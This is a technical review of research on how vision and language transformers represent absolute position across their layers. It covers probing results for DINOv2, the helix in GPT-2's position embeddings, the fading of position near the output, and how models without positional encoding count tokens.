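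The study may also understate the role of position, because any position code that differs between scenes counts as content here.

### Exact position falls while coarse position holds

Pawlowsky and colleagues found that coordinate R² in DINOv2 stays roughly level across the layers, which seems to conflict with the collapse in exact accuracy. They suggest that the model loses "token-perfect" position but keeps the broad trend. The worked grid shows that this is possible. With the row-and-column code, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.93 patches lowers exact accuracy from 100% to 20% but lowers R² only from 1 to 0.96, a change that is hard to see on a graph.

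The difference between exact and coarse position is enough to resolve the contradiction for DINOv2, but this explanation is unproven because the two measurements come from different experiments.

| | Exact position by layer | Coordinate R² by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Study | *Into the Rabbit Hull* | Pawlowsky and colleagues |
| Model | DINOv2-B, 768 dimensions | DINOv2-S, 384 dimensions |
| Images | ImageNet photographs | Microscope images of materials |
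| Grid | 16 × 16 patches | Roughly 43 to 57 patches per side |
| Data for fitting a probe | A million images | About 2.5% of the patches of one image |

The choice of images could matter a great deal. Photographs contain many kinds of object, so patch content varies widely, and this variation can hide small differences in position. The microscope images look much the same throughout, so position stands out more. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect that positional bias is stronger, or less mixed with meaning, in images unlike those the model trained on. An exact-position probe might therefore stay more accurate in the late layers on microscope images, while coordinate R² might fall with depth on photographs.

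The second large difference is that Pawlowsky and colleagues fit a new probe to each image, so the probe can use directions that track position in that image alone. When they trained a probe on one microscope image and applied it to another, R² for the final features of DINOv2-S fell from 0.80 to 0.59. On a photograph of a texture, it fell to 0.49. Much of the position code is therefore common to all images, but the within-image score overstates how much. The exact-position probes had a harder task because they had to work across all photographs at once. We don't know whether coordinate R² would stay level across layers if the coordinate probes had to do the same.

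Model size adds a smaller uncertainty, since a profile from one size may not hold for another. On the microscope images, R² for the final features was 0.86 in DINOv2-S and 0.76 in DINOv2-B, so the larger model may lose more coarse position, although both scored 0.89 on white noise. Krishna Kumar found that the position embedding becomes stronger relative to patch content as supervised models grow, with a ratio of 0.69 in the small model and 1.69 in the large one.

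The supervised model is harder to explain. It ends at about the same exact accuracy as DINOv2, but Pawlowsky and colleagues measured a coordinate R² of only 0.07 for a supervised ViT-B. In the row-and-column code, an exact accuracy of 20% would go with a high R², so the difference between exact and coarse position cannot by itself explain both results.

One possible reason is the amount of training data. At the image sizes Pawlowsky and colleagues used, 2.5% of the patches is only a few dozen examples, while the hidden state has 768 dimensions. A probe trained on so few examples will find position if it is one of the strongest signals, as it may be in DINOv2, but will miss it if it is weak. The exact-position probe for the supervised model was trained on about a million patches, so it could detect a much weaker signal. If so, position is still present in the supervised model but greatly weakened.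 Image content may also have raised the exact-position score, since sky, for example, is usually at the top of a photograph. Running both probes on the same images, at every layer of both models, would separate these explanations.

### Does the training objective explain the difference?

Comparing DINOv2 with a supervised model suggests that learning without labels preserves position, but the two models differ in other ways. DINOv2-B has smaller patches and register tokens. According to *Franca*, it was also trained on a curated dataset, LVD-142M, and distilled from a much larger DINOv2 model, so it learned partly by imitating that model's output. Any of these differences could affect how DINOv2-B handles position.

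Pawlowsky and colleagues tested more models and saw a similar divide. Most models trained without labels scored high on coordinate R², and most supervised ones scored low. The team writes that it has not yet explained why. The possible explanations are all conjecture at present.

The first possible explanation is that DINOv2 is trained with masked patches. It learns to match a teacher network's description of the whole image and to predict the teacher's description of the masked patches. A masked patch has no content of its own at the input, so only its position distinguishes it from other masked patches. The model needs that position until attention has gathered enough information from the surroundings to make a prediction, which could explain why exact position survives to layer 8 and then fades. The original DINO is a counterexample, because its base version was trained without masked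 patches and still scored 0.71, close to DINOv2-B's 0.76.

Another possibility is that position survives when the model must produce an output for each patch. When a classifier reads only the class token, training doesn't directly reward keeping the patches distinct in the last layer. The image segmentation model SAM, which learned from labels but was trained to outline objects, fits this idea with a score of 0.77. However, SAM began from a model trained without labels and may have inherited its position code from that model. The original DINO also counts against this explanation, because its training objective, like a classifier's, applies to a description of the whole image.

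Older evidence suggests that the way a classifier produces its answer affects how closely patch tokens stay tied to their original positions. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compares a supervised model that classifies from the class token with one that averages all the tokens. In the first model, tokens in the higher layers stayed closely tied to the image patch where they started, but averaging weakened this tie. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise reports that patches keep their spatial information until the last layer, which acts much like an averaging step.

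These results are consistent with the flattened grid because they concern a token's content. A token can still describe the patch of fur it started from without recording that the fur was in row 3. The results also show that changing only the readout can alter how a network organises an image in its upper layers.

The late layers may also lose exact position because they specialise in the meaning of the image. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, trained linear probes on the 24-layer version of DINOv2. Probes for surface orientation did best at layer 18, probes for distance from the camera at layer 21, and probes for object category at layer 24. This order fits a gradual shift from geometry to meaning, although distance and orientation are properties of the scene, not of a patch's place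 in the grid.

The same study shows that models trained without labels differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues fitted a distance probe to four layers at once and measured how much each layer contributed. In DINOv2, the two middle layers contributed 72% and the last layer 10%. The last layer contributed 19% in a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in the missing pixels of an image, and 22% in iBOT, which predicts descriptions of masked patches. If patch position varies with the objective in a similar way, "supervised" and "self-supervised" are too broad to predict what a model's last layers will retain.

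## What shape does position take inside language models?

A token's position in a text is a single number, so a language model can represent positions as points along a curve. Researchers have plotted this curve mainly in models from 2018 to 2024, where it is usually smooth and often winds into a spiral. A vision transformer can arrange positions on a sheet instead, because a patch's position in an image takes two numbers.

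### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has a learned APE for 1,024 positions, each a vector of 768 dimensions in the smallest version. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to these vectors and found that three dimensions account for about 90% of their variance. In those three dimensions, the positions follow a helix, except for the very first and last, which lie off the curve. The helix is clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia compared, including five that Stanford researchers trained, and faint in the ninth, OpenAI's largest version.

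A simple helix has the coordinates

p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct),

where r is the radius, ω is the angle the curve turns per token, and c is its rise per token. Going back one token is the same movement everywhere on the curve: a turn by −ω and a step of −c. This could help a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. If the head's weights turn the circular part of the query back by ω, position adds

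r² cos(ω(i − 1 − j))

to the score between a query at i and a key at j. Within one turn of the helix, this is largest at j = i − 1, so a single set of weights works at every position. A straight line would not allow this. The score would then be a linear function of j, which can only be largest at one end of the text.

But the peak is very flat. If the helix turned once every 500 tokens, the score one token away from the peak would be only 0.008% lower, and noise would easily hide the difference. A head can use the slope of the cosine instead. If the query is rotated a further quarter turn, the score near the current token rises by about 1.3% of r² with each token. The causal mask removes all later tokens, so the current token scores highest. If the head also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, the previous token scores highest instead. The early previous-token heads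 in GPT-2 small appear to work this way, although they read position from hidden states that earlier layers have already changed.

Coiling also keeps the position vectors similar in length, whereas a long straight line would make some much longer than others. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that in three sizes of GPT-2 the lengths vary only moderately after the first hundred tokens. This matters because GPT-2 rescales each vector to a standard length before attention. A word's vector w therefore gets divided by the length of w + p, where p is the position vector. The largest cosine similarity Gibson found between a word vector and a position vector was 0.15, so the two are nearly perpendicular and

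|w + p| ≈ √(|w|² + |p|²).

If |p| is almost constant, the rescaling depends on the word but hardly on its position in the text. Gibson did not test whether training produces the shape because of this benefit.

### Smooth curves across layers

Song and Zhong looked for similar curves deeper in the network. They computed the positional basis in four language models with three position schemes and plotted it along its two strongest directions. In all four models, the positions formed a continuous, often spiral curve from layer to layer. The curve was more complicated in BERT, perhaps because BERT learned to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one.

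| Model | Position scheme | Estimated rank | Relative size | Cosine similarity with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned APE | 11–12 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | Learned APE | 13 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 9 | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

These figures are averages over layers, and the ranges cover web text, Wikipedia and, for Llama 2, code. The rank is the ScreeNOT estimate, the relative size is the ratio of largest singular values, and the last column compares the pos and ctx vectors.

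Position takes up few dimensions in every model, but the size of the position signal differs greatly. It is among the largest signals in GPT-2 and a minor one in Llama 2. This difference fits the models' position schemes, but the Llama 2 model is also more than fifty times larger, so the scheme may not be the only cause.

On web text, the stable rank in GPT-2 stays between 1.9 and 2.2 until the last layer, close to a circle's value of 2. In Llama 2 it is close to 1 in most of the layers measured, so any spiral is a small deviation from a straight line. Consistent with this, *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports single coordinates of the hidden state whose average value rises or falls steadily with position. However, the paper searched specifically for such coordinates, so its result doesn't show that the rest of the position code is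 equally simple.

Song and Zhong say that the positional basis may collapse into fewer dimensions in the last few layers. In GPT-2's last layer, the stable rank falls from 2.2 to 1.5 on web text, while the ScreeNOT estimate rises from 9 to 12. One direction becomes more dominant, but weaker positional directions are still detectable.

The curve remained when Song and Zhong gave BLOOM sequences of random tokens, which suggests that it does not merely reflect how texts tend to begin and develop. They also argue that it does not persist across layers just because each layer adds its output to the previous hidden state. Their evidence is that GPT-2's hidden states grow about a hundredfold in norm from input to output, and that those at the input are nearly perpendicular to those at every later layer. This evidence is weak because whole hidden states contain much besides position. Comparing the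 positional bases of different layers would be a more direct test.

### Why smoothness means few dimensions

Song and Zhong proved a theorem that links the smoothness of the curve to its low rank. Let Gᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between pos(i) and pos(j), for T positions. If G changes smoothly as i and j change, a few slow waves can reproduce it:

(1/T) ‖G − (FB)(FB)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6M / (8k)ᵐ.

The columns of F are the k slowest waves in a fixed series of cosines, and B is a matrix that mixes them. The double bars stand for the largest singular value of the error, the part of G that the mixed waves don't reproduce. M limits how abruptly G changes, which the theorem measures by taking differences between neighbouring entries m times along the rows and m times along the columns. It first extends G with mirror images of itself to avoid a jump at the edges. The smoother G is, the faster the error falls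 as k grows. A matrix built from k waves has a rank of at most k, so a smooth G is also close to a low-rank matrix.

In the simplest case, the similarity is

Gᵢⱼ = cos(2π(i − j)/T).

Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, this is the inner product of p(i) and p(j), where

p(t) = (cos(2πt/T), sin(2πt/T)).

The positions lie evenly spaced on a circle, and the rank is 2 however long the text is. With T = 4, they are (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Neighbours have a similarity of 0 and opposite points −1. A circle has the drawback of placing the last token next to the first. Adding a third coordinate that rises slowly along the text separates the two ends and turns the circle into a helix.

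For this circle, the theorem's error bound with m = 1 is about 30/k. Using no waves at all leaves an error of only 0.5, so the bound is uninformative until k reaches about 60, although the circle has only two dimensions. A higher m doesn't help, because the mirroring creates a kink at the edges. The theorem explains why smoothness favours low rank, but the rank of about 10 in real models is an empirical finding.

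Measurements also show that a few low frequencies dominate in GPT-2. The three lowest account for 95% of the positional similarity matrix, by squared size, and the ten lowest for 99.7%. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only on addition, the ten lowest account for about half.

A related theory explains why other sequences form curves inside language models. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two time words, such as months or years, occur together depends only on the time between them. They prove that word vectors learned from these frequencies then vary as sine waves along each principal component. Months form a circle because they repeat, while years form an open curve with ripples. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result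 to other symmetries, such as that of a sphere.

Karkada and colleagues also show that a linear probe can estimate the year more precisely with each faster wave added. If the same holds for token positions, the strong slow waves give a token's rough position and the weaker fast ones separate it from its neighbours. A model could then lose a token's exact position before its rough one, as DINOv2 seems to do. But the theory concerns words whose meanings lie on a timeline, and applying it to token positions would require showing that the similarity between two positions also depends only on the distance between them.

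*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) derives a three-dimensional code for token positions. This code reproduces a set of target distances between positions far better than the original sine and cosine waves do, with a mismatch score of 0.047 against 18.98. The code comes from a formula, and it is an open question whether training would produce it.

### How attention can separate position from content

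An attention head can treat position and content separately if they lie in perpendicular directions. If we ignore the overall average, each hidden state is the sum of a positional part p and a remainder c. The attention score between tokens i and j is then, as in the vision models, the sum of a positional term pᵢᵀWpⱼ, a content term cᵢᵀWcⱼ and two mixed terms, pᵢᵀWcⱼ and cᵢᵀWpⱼ.

Perpendicular parts do not remove the two mixed terms by themselves, because W could turn a content direction into a positional one. In many heads of GPT-2, however, Song and Zhong found that W is roughly

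W ≈ VLVᵀ + D,

where the columns of V are the main positional directions, L is a small matrix and D is diagonal. In the ideal case, D multiplies every vector by the same number δ. Content has no component along V, so Vᵀc = 0 and the mixed term pᵢᵀWcⱼ reduces to δpᵢᵀcⱼ, which is also 0. The other mixed term vanishes in the same way, leaving one purely positional term and one purely content term. Softmax takes the exponential of their sum, so each token's weight is proportional to a position factor times a content factor.

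Song and Zhong used this split to examine individual heads in GPT-2. In heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, the positional term produces most of the attention pattern. Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it. Their pattern comes from the content term, so they match tokens instead of attending a fixed distance back.

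The evidence that position and context are nearly perpendicular is strong only for GPT-2 and BERT. Song and Zhong put the similarity expected by chance at about 0.1, and the averages for BLOOM and Llama 2 are higher. Attention scores in newer models may still split into two terms. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) approximates the scores in large language models as the sum of one term that depends on the query and key and another that depends on the query and the distance between tokens. This sum has a correlation above 0.95 with the true scores. The result supports the split but not the perpendicular arrangement, because RoPE can supply the distance term even if the hidden states have no positional part.

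### What happens beyond the context window

A model's context window is the longest text it can normally handle, usually the longest it saw in training. Beyond it, a model with a learned APE has either no position vector or one that training never changed from its random starting value. RoPE defines a rotation for every position, but many RoPE models also fail on texts longer than their context window. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) analyses the difference between learned APE and RoPE in a one-layer model that must copy a token from a fixed number of places back.

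In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024), Dong, Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden states. They continued training several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different position schemes and a window of 2,048 tokens. Their "positional vector" is μ + pos(t), which they estimated from 32,000 texts.

After the first layer, only the first four or so tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, all tokens did. Dong and colleagues tested whether later tokens get their position information from the first ones by removing pos(t) from the attention values of the first four tokens. In the RoPE version, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6 to over 1,000. The same change to tokens 4 to 256 had almost no effect. They conclude that the first tokens serve as anchors for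 the position of all later ones.

However, they also found that deleting the values of the first four tokens entirely raised perplexity only to 12. Removing more information did less damage, so lost position information cannot explain the whole effect. The first tokens receive a large share of attention, and an unusual value there probably spreads to every later token. The anchor explanation is more convincing for the version with no positional encoding, where both changes raised perplexity above 1,000.

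Positional vectors leave their usual range when a text runs past the context window. Dong and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B texts twice as long as its 8,192-token context window, and perplexity rose from 7 to over 1,000. The positional vectors beyond the window had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with those inside it. Later tokens' attention to the first token fell from 0.47 to 0.005. Two TinyLlama versions that attend only to a window of recent tokens still predicted well at 8,192 tokens, and their positional vectors stayed close to those inside the context window.

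Dynamic NTK, a method for letting a model read longer texts without retraining, slows down RoPE's rotations. When Dong and colleagues used it to double the text length, perplexity stayed at 6 and the positional curve stretched by a factor of about two, so a token at position 4,000 got roughly the vector that position 2,000 had before.

To test whether the positional vectors cause the failure, the researchers stretched the curve in the version with no positional encoding. At the fourth layer, they replaced the positional vector of every token after the first four with one from a stretched copy of the curve. On books cut to 4,096 tokens, perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 16, compared with 12 for the unmodified model on 2,048 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the lowest perplexity was 74. This is good evidence that unfamiliar positional vectors cause much of the failure in that model. In RoPE models,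 the rotations also go beyond their trained range, and the study does not separate the two causes.

### Do newer models have the same curve?

Most of this evidence comes from models several years old, and there seems to be no full replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) also studied older models, GPT-2 Large and the first LLaMA 7B. The GPT-2 helix was clear in the middle layers, with a regular pattern in every pair of the six strongest directions. In LLaMA, the early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones, and even this pattern disappeared in the weaker directions.

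The cloud may mean that LLaMA hardly distinguishes later positions, or noise may be hiding a faint curve. Ning and colleagues averaged only 64 texts for LLaMA, compared with 6,400 in Song and Zhong's study of Llama 2, and averaging a hundred times fewer texts leaves about ten times as much noise, enough to hide such a curve. The tail agrees with *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026), which found that absolute position affects attention mainly at the first few tokens in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral.

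Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, studied a newer model, Llama 4 Scout, which alternates RoPE and NoPE layers. They repeated a block of 2,048 tokens 64 times and compared the hidden states of the last content token in each block. These hidden states became less similar with each layer, and their similarity did not fall steadily with the distance between blocks. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the many rotation speeds in RoPE.

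That explanation is doubtful if, as they state, the blocks could not attend to one another. The offsets within a block are the same wherever the block appears, so RoPE alone should give identical hidden states in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors or some other part of the model that depends on absolute position could have caused the differences. The test also used a single text, so it cannot show whether the model's average hidden states form a smooth curve.

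*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a smooth spiral in Gemma 3 4B, a 2025 model, by averaging over a token's character position within its line rather than its position in the whole text.

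## Does absolute position fade with depth in text models, and what makes it fade?

In most text models that researchers have probed layer by layer, absolute position gets harder to decode towards the output, often sharply near the last layer. The best-supported explanation is that the last layers predict words, and a token's place in a long text is little help in choosing one. Most of the evidence, however, comes from small or older models.

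### Nearest neighbours under three training tasks

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer models of the same design to translate sentences, predict the next word or fill in masked words. All the models had the same training text and starting weights. For translation, they studied the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence.

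"The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer" examined 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 common words. For each occurrence, it found the five other occurrences of the same word with the closest hidden states and averaged how far their positions in their sentences differed from that of the original. A small average means that occurrences at similar positions have similar hidden states. The average grew with depth in the two models that predict words. It grew less in the translation encoder, where a plot of the occurrences of "it" still showed an order by position in the last layer.

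Voita and colleagues explain this by what each task requires. A translation model's decoder receives all the encoder's hidden states and can use the word order they contain. In a language model, the last hidden state is used only to predict the next word. The masked-word model supports this account. Information about the word itself fades in its lower layers and returns in the top two, where the model has to predict the word. Information about position keeps fading, since the model never has to predict it. The causal mask cannot explain the difference between this model and the translation encoder, because both attend to the whole sentence.

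However, the neighbour measure does not distinguish weakened positional information from lost positional information. Suppose we compare "it" at position 5 with "it" at position 6 in a very different context and "it" at position 20 in a similar context. Let the differences in context contribute distances of 3 and 1, respectively, and let each token of offset add 1 in a perpendicular direction. The squared distances are then 1 + 9 = 10 and 225 + 1 = 226, so the nearest neighbour is at position 6. If each token of offset adds only 0.1, the squared distances are 0.01 + 9 = 9.01 and 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, so the nearest neighbour is at position 20. A probe that reads the positional direction could do equally well in both cases.

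### An encoder with a separate position stream

Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, used probes instead. They trained four small encoders to fill in masked words. Each encoder has six layers, six heads per layer and a limit of 512 tokens. Three are ordinary designs with 720-dimensional hidden states. Of these three, one uses a learned APE, one uses RoPE, and one adds a learned bias to the attention scores for each range of relative distances.

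The fourth encoder keeps two vectors per token, a 720-dimensional content stream and a 48-dimensional position stream that starts as a learned position vector. Each stream has its own queries, keys and values. Each attention head adds the content score, the position score and a relative bias, then uses the resulting weights to update both streams. Only the feed-forward network, which takes both streams as input and updates both, can move information directly from one to the other. The word-prediction head, a final linear map that scores every word in the vocabulary, takes only the content stream as input.

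At each layer, the researchers fitted a coordinate probe on 400 documents of 512 tokens and tested it on 100 others. The R² values were as follows.

| Hidden state | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned APE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Relative bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
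| Separate streams: position | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | – |
| Separate streams: content | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The paper reports the R² for the last layer of the APE encoder as 0.34 in its text and 0.24 in its table, but the fall is large either way. Positions from 1 to 512 have a standard deviation of about 148, so an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 tokens, 0.82 to 63 tokens and 0.24 to 129. The probe had about 200,000 training tokens for 720 dimensions, enough to pick out even a weak signal. Coarse position therefore seems to become less linearly decodable, not just weaker in signal. These probes don't show what happens to exact position, which could disappear earlier.

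The RoPE encoder's score never exceeds 0.32, so it represents little absolute position that could fade. Still, the score drops in the last layer of all three ordinary encoders, whichever position-encoding scheme they use.

### What the position stream comes to represent

Two principal components account for 94% of the variance of the learned vectors that start the position stream, and both vary slowly along the text. In the ordinary APE encoder, the top two account for only 23% and vary rapidly. Lequeu and colleagues suggest that absolute position can be simpler when a model also has relative position. An encoder with only an APE must get both the broad layout of a document and the order of neighbouring words from the same vectors, which probably requires components that vary rapidly.

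The position stream also groups tokens by sentence. In a plot of one long document, tokens from the same sentence form clusters that become more distinct in deeper layers. The input position vectors contain no information about punctuation, so the information about sentence boundaries must come from the content stream. When the researchers trained a version with a separate feed-forward network for each stream, the clusters did not form.

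The plot is better evidence for this than the accompanying probe. The probe predicts a sentence's number in the document from the position stream and scores between 0.85 and 0.94. But sentence numbers rise with token numbers, so the probe would score well on a smooth position code even without clusters.

The content stream encodes how far a token is into its sentence, with R² reaching 0.76, compared with at most 0.06 in the position stream. R² reaches 0.73 in the RoPE encoder, so a model with little absolute position information can still represent a token's progress through its sentence.

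### Does word prediction cause the fall?

To test the cause, Lequeu and colleagues retrained the two-stream encoder, changing only the word-prediction head so that it read all 768 dimensions. The probes gave similar results for both versions through the first five layers. In the sixth, R² on the position stream dropped substantially only in the retrained version, whose head read that stream.

The form of the head suggests why. If a hidden state is the sum of content c and position p, the head gives word v the score

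uᵥ·(c + p) = uᵥ·c + uᵥ·p,

where uᵥ is the head's weight vector for that word. The second term raises or lowers the word's score according to its place in the document. If "river" is as likely at token 100 as at token 400, this term should be the same at both. Training can achieve this by making uᵥ perpendicular to the directions in which p varies, or by removing the variation in p before the head reads it. The last layer may also overwrite p with information that helps to predict the word. The drop in R² fits either removal or overwriting, and the experiment does not separate them.

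This is stronger evidence than a comparison between ready-made models, because only the input to the head changed. But in the original version, nothing reads the position stream after the sixth layer, so training never adjusts what that layer writes into it. Position may survive there only because the residual stream carries it forward. The experiment shows that word prediction can make a model discard position, but not whether a different task would make the last layer preserve it.

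Losing absolute position seems to do little harm on ordinary benchmarks. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the original two-stream encoder scored 0.78, and the APE and RoPE encoders both scored 0.79. But when probes had to recover the order of sentences, the two-stream encoder scored 0.89, the APE encoder 0.72, and the RoPE encoder 0.65. A RoPE encoder with 768 dimensions scored 0.63, so extra dimensions alone do not explain the two-stream encoder's higher score. The two-stream encoder is also the only one with both absolute and relative position.

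These encoders each have only six layers and read at most 512 tokens. Lequeu and colleagues chose encoders because a decoder, which generates text from left to right, can also infer position from its causal mask. It is an open question whether the same separation works in decoders.

### The same fall in decoders

Position also fades near the output of decoders. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, probed every layer of four 24-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter decoders. One used a learned APE, one sinusoidal encoding, one ALiBi and one no positional encoding. The probe, a small nonlinear network, predicted which of 1,024 positions a token held, and they scored it by the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

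All four models lost a significant amount of position information in their final layers. The probe was nonlinear, so a switch from a linear code to a simple nonlinear one would not explain the loss. In the model without positional encoding, the probe started at chance, but by the middle layer it located tokens about as well as in the model with a learned APE. The final layers therefore discard position information that the model computed as well as information supplied at the input.

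Depth alone does not seem to make absolute position fade. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors to an untrained decoder with no positional encoding and found that adding layers made position easier to read. The decline in the later layers of trained models is therefore probably learned, and Chi and colleagues suggest that higher layers come to rely more on meaning. They tested only decoders without positional encoding, so their result does not show how depth alone would affect an APE.

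There seem to be few layer-by-layer measurements of position in text decoders from 2025 or 2026. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) probed a 24-layer decoder with 114 million parameters, but it reports a result for position in the residual stream only at layer 12, so it can't show whether position fades with depth. At that layer, a linear probe picked the correct one of 16 position ranges for a token 37% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

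*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) reports how well a linear probe recovers position at each layer of a 22-layer decoder, but for image tokens. The probe's accuracy rises with depth, then falls from layer 16 onwards. The paper suggests that late layers generally discard surface features as they approach next-token prediction. The model also mixes RoPE and NoPE layers, but the paper does not attribute the fall to this schedule and notes that it has no model with RoPE in every layer for comparison.

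Ruscio and colleagues estimated how much of absolute position's effect on attention comes from the residual stream. This share stays flat with depth in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 and rises in Mistral. The result does not contradict the probe results, because the total effect can shrink while the share stays constant, and affecting attention is different from being readable by a probe.

### Do later layers still need position?

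Another possible explanation is that attention uses position mainly in the early layers, so the model doesn't need to keep it after that. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head's behavior positional if the attention score at each position stays the same whichever token is there, and symbolic if each token keeps its score wherever it moves.

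A head can act both positionally and symbolically only if it gives every token the same score. Suppose token a is at place 1 and token b is at place 2, and we move b to place 1. If the head acts positionally, b now gets the score a had there. If it acts symbolically, b keeps the score it had at place 2. The scores of a and b must therefore be equal. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which the variance of the scores is at most the sum of the head's average squared departures from positional and symbolic behaviour.

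They gave Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, swapped blocks of the list, and checked whether each head's attention stayed in place or followed the content. Attention tended to stay in place in early layers (positional heads) and follow the content in late layers (symbolic heads).

Gu and colleagues found a more extreme concentration in six-layer RoPE decoders that they trained to report the distance between two marked words. Switching off one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while switching off other heads had little effect. The pattern did not appear in a model without positional encoding, or when the task was to count marked words. A model with RoPE in only one or two heads did almost as well as one with RoPE in all of them.

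They also tested whether models depend on position vectors in their hidden states. In a model with only an APE, removing a token's position vector did more damage throughout the network than removing a random vector of the same length. In a model with both an APE and RoPE, the difference vanished after the second layer. A model with another source of relative position may stop relying on the input vectors early. Alternatively, early layers may have re-encoded position in a form that subtracting the original vector doesn't remove.

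This concentration is less clear in other models. In the decoder that S and colleagues studied, previous-token heads are mainly in layers 1 to 5, but one of the three strongest is in layer 10. In the two-stream encoder, Lequeu and colleagues classed only 9 of the 36 heads as specialised in matching content, and the position stream strongly affected the others. Even in the last layer, some heads used the position stream to group tokens by sentence.

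Deep layers can also be sensitive to relative position. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) estimated how much each input word contributes to a prediction through each layer of four language models. The most recent words contributed a larger share in deeper layers, and scrambling the words hardly changed this pattern. The pattern concerns distance from the end of the input, which a model can track without storing absolute positions.

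Because the model uses position early, later layers can lose it without harm, but this does not explain why they cancel or overwrite it. The two explanations are compatible if later layers keep position for as long as attention uses it, while discarding it helps word prediction. No attention layer reads the final hidden state, so only word prediction determines what that state should contain. This would explain the sudden drop in position information in the last layer of the APE encoder. It would explain the drop over several final layers in decoders only if attention stopped using position earlier there.

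### Could growing content drown out position?

Position might also fade because the content part of the hidden state grows while the positional part stays the same size. No study seems to have tested this directly. Such growth would make a token's nearest neighbours depend less on position, so it could explain the results of Voita and colleagues even if no information were lost. However, the positional share of the hidden state varies greatly between models, as the relative norms in GPT-2 and Llama 2 show.

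As in the worked grid, a linear probe can ignore growth in directions perpendicular to position, but growth along the positional directions acts as noise. If position in the APE encoder occupied one direction and kept a constant variance S, with noise N along the same direction, then

R² = S / (S + N).

N is 0.22 times S when R² is 0.82 and about 3.2 times S when R² is 0.24, so the variance of the noise would have to grow 14-fold in the last layer alone. Gradual growth in noise fits the slow decline over the first five layers better than it fits this jump.

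The two-stream experiment is further evidence against growth as the main cause of the late fall. The position stream has its own 48 dimensions, so content growing in the other 720 cannot interfere with a probe that reads only those 48. Yet position still faded when the word-prediction head read them. Content could have entered the position stream through the feed-forward network, but position faded only when the head read the stream, so word prediction would still be the underlying cause.

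Word identity also fades near the output, which fits an explanation based on the training task better than one specific to position. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, declined, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end. At that point, the current word and its position are both less useful for predicting the next word.

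## How do models that store no position vector still locate tokens?

Models that store no position vector can infer position from the edges of the input. In a left-to-right language model, the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, the second to itself and the first, and so on. In an image model, a patch on the border has no neighbours on one side. In both cases, attention gives different results at different positions, and later layers can use the difference.

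### Counting tokens with a causal mask

*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi et al., 2023) proves that a decoder with no positional encoding can compute absolute position in its first layer. The construction assumes that every text begins with a special start token, and it uses three dimensions of the hidden state. The first is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. The third starts at 0 and will hold the result.

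One attention head computes its keys from the first dimension only, so all keys are the same and all scores are equal. The token at position t therefore gives a weight of 1/t to each of the t tokens it can see. The head takes its values from the second dimension, so the start token has a value of 1 and the rest have 0. The output is

(1/t) × 1 + ((t − 1)/t) × 0 = 1/t.

The head writes 1/t into the third dimension, and a large enough feed-forward network can turn 1/t into t. Without the mask, every token in a text of length T would get the same output, 1/T.

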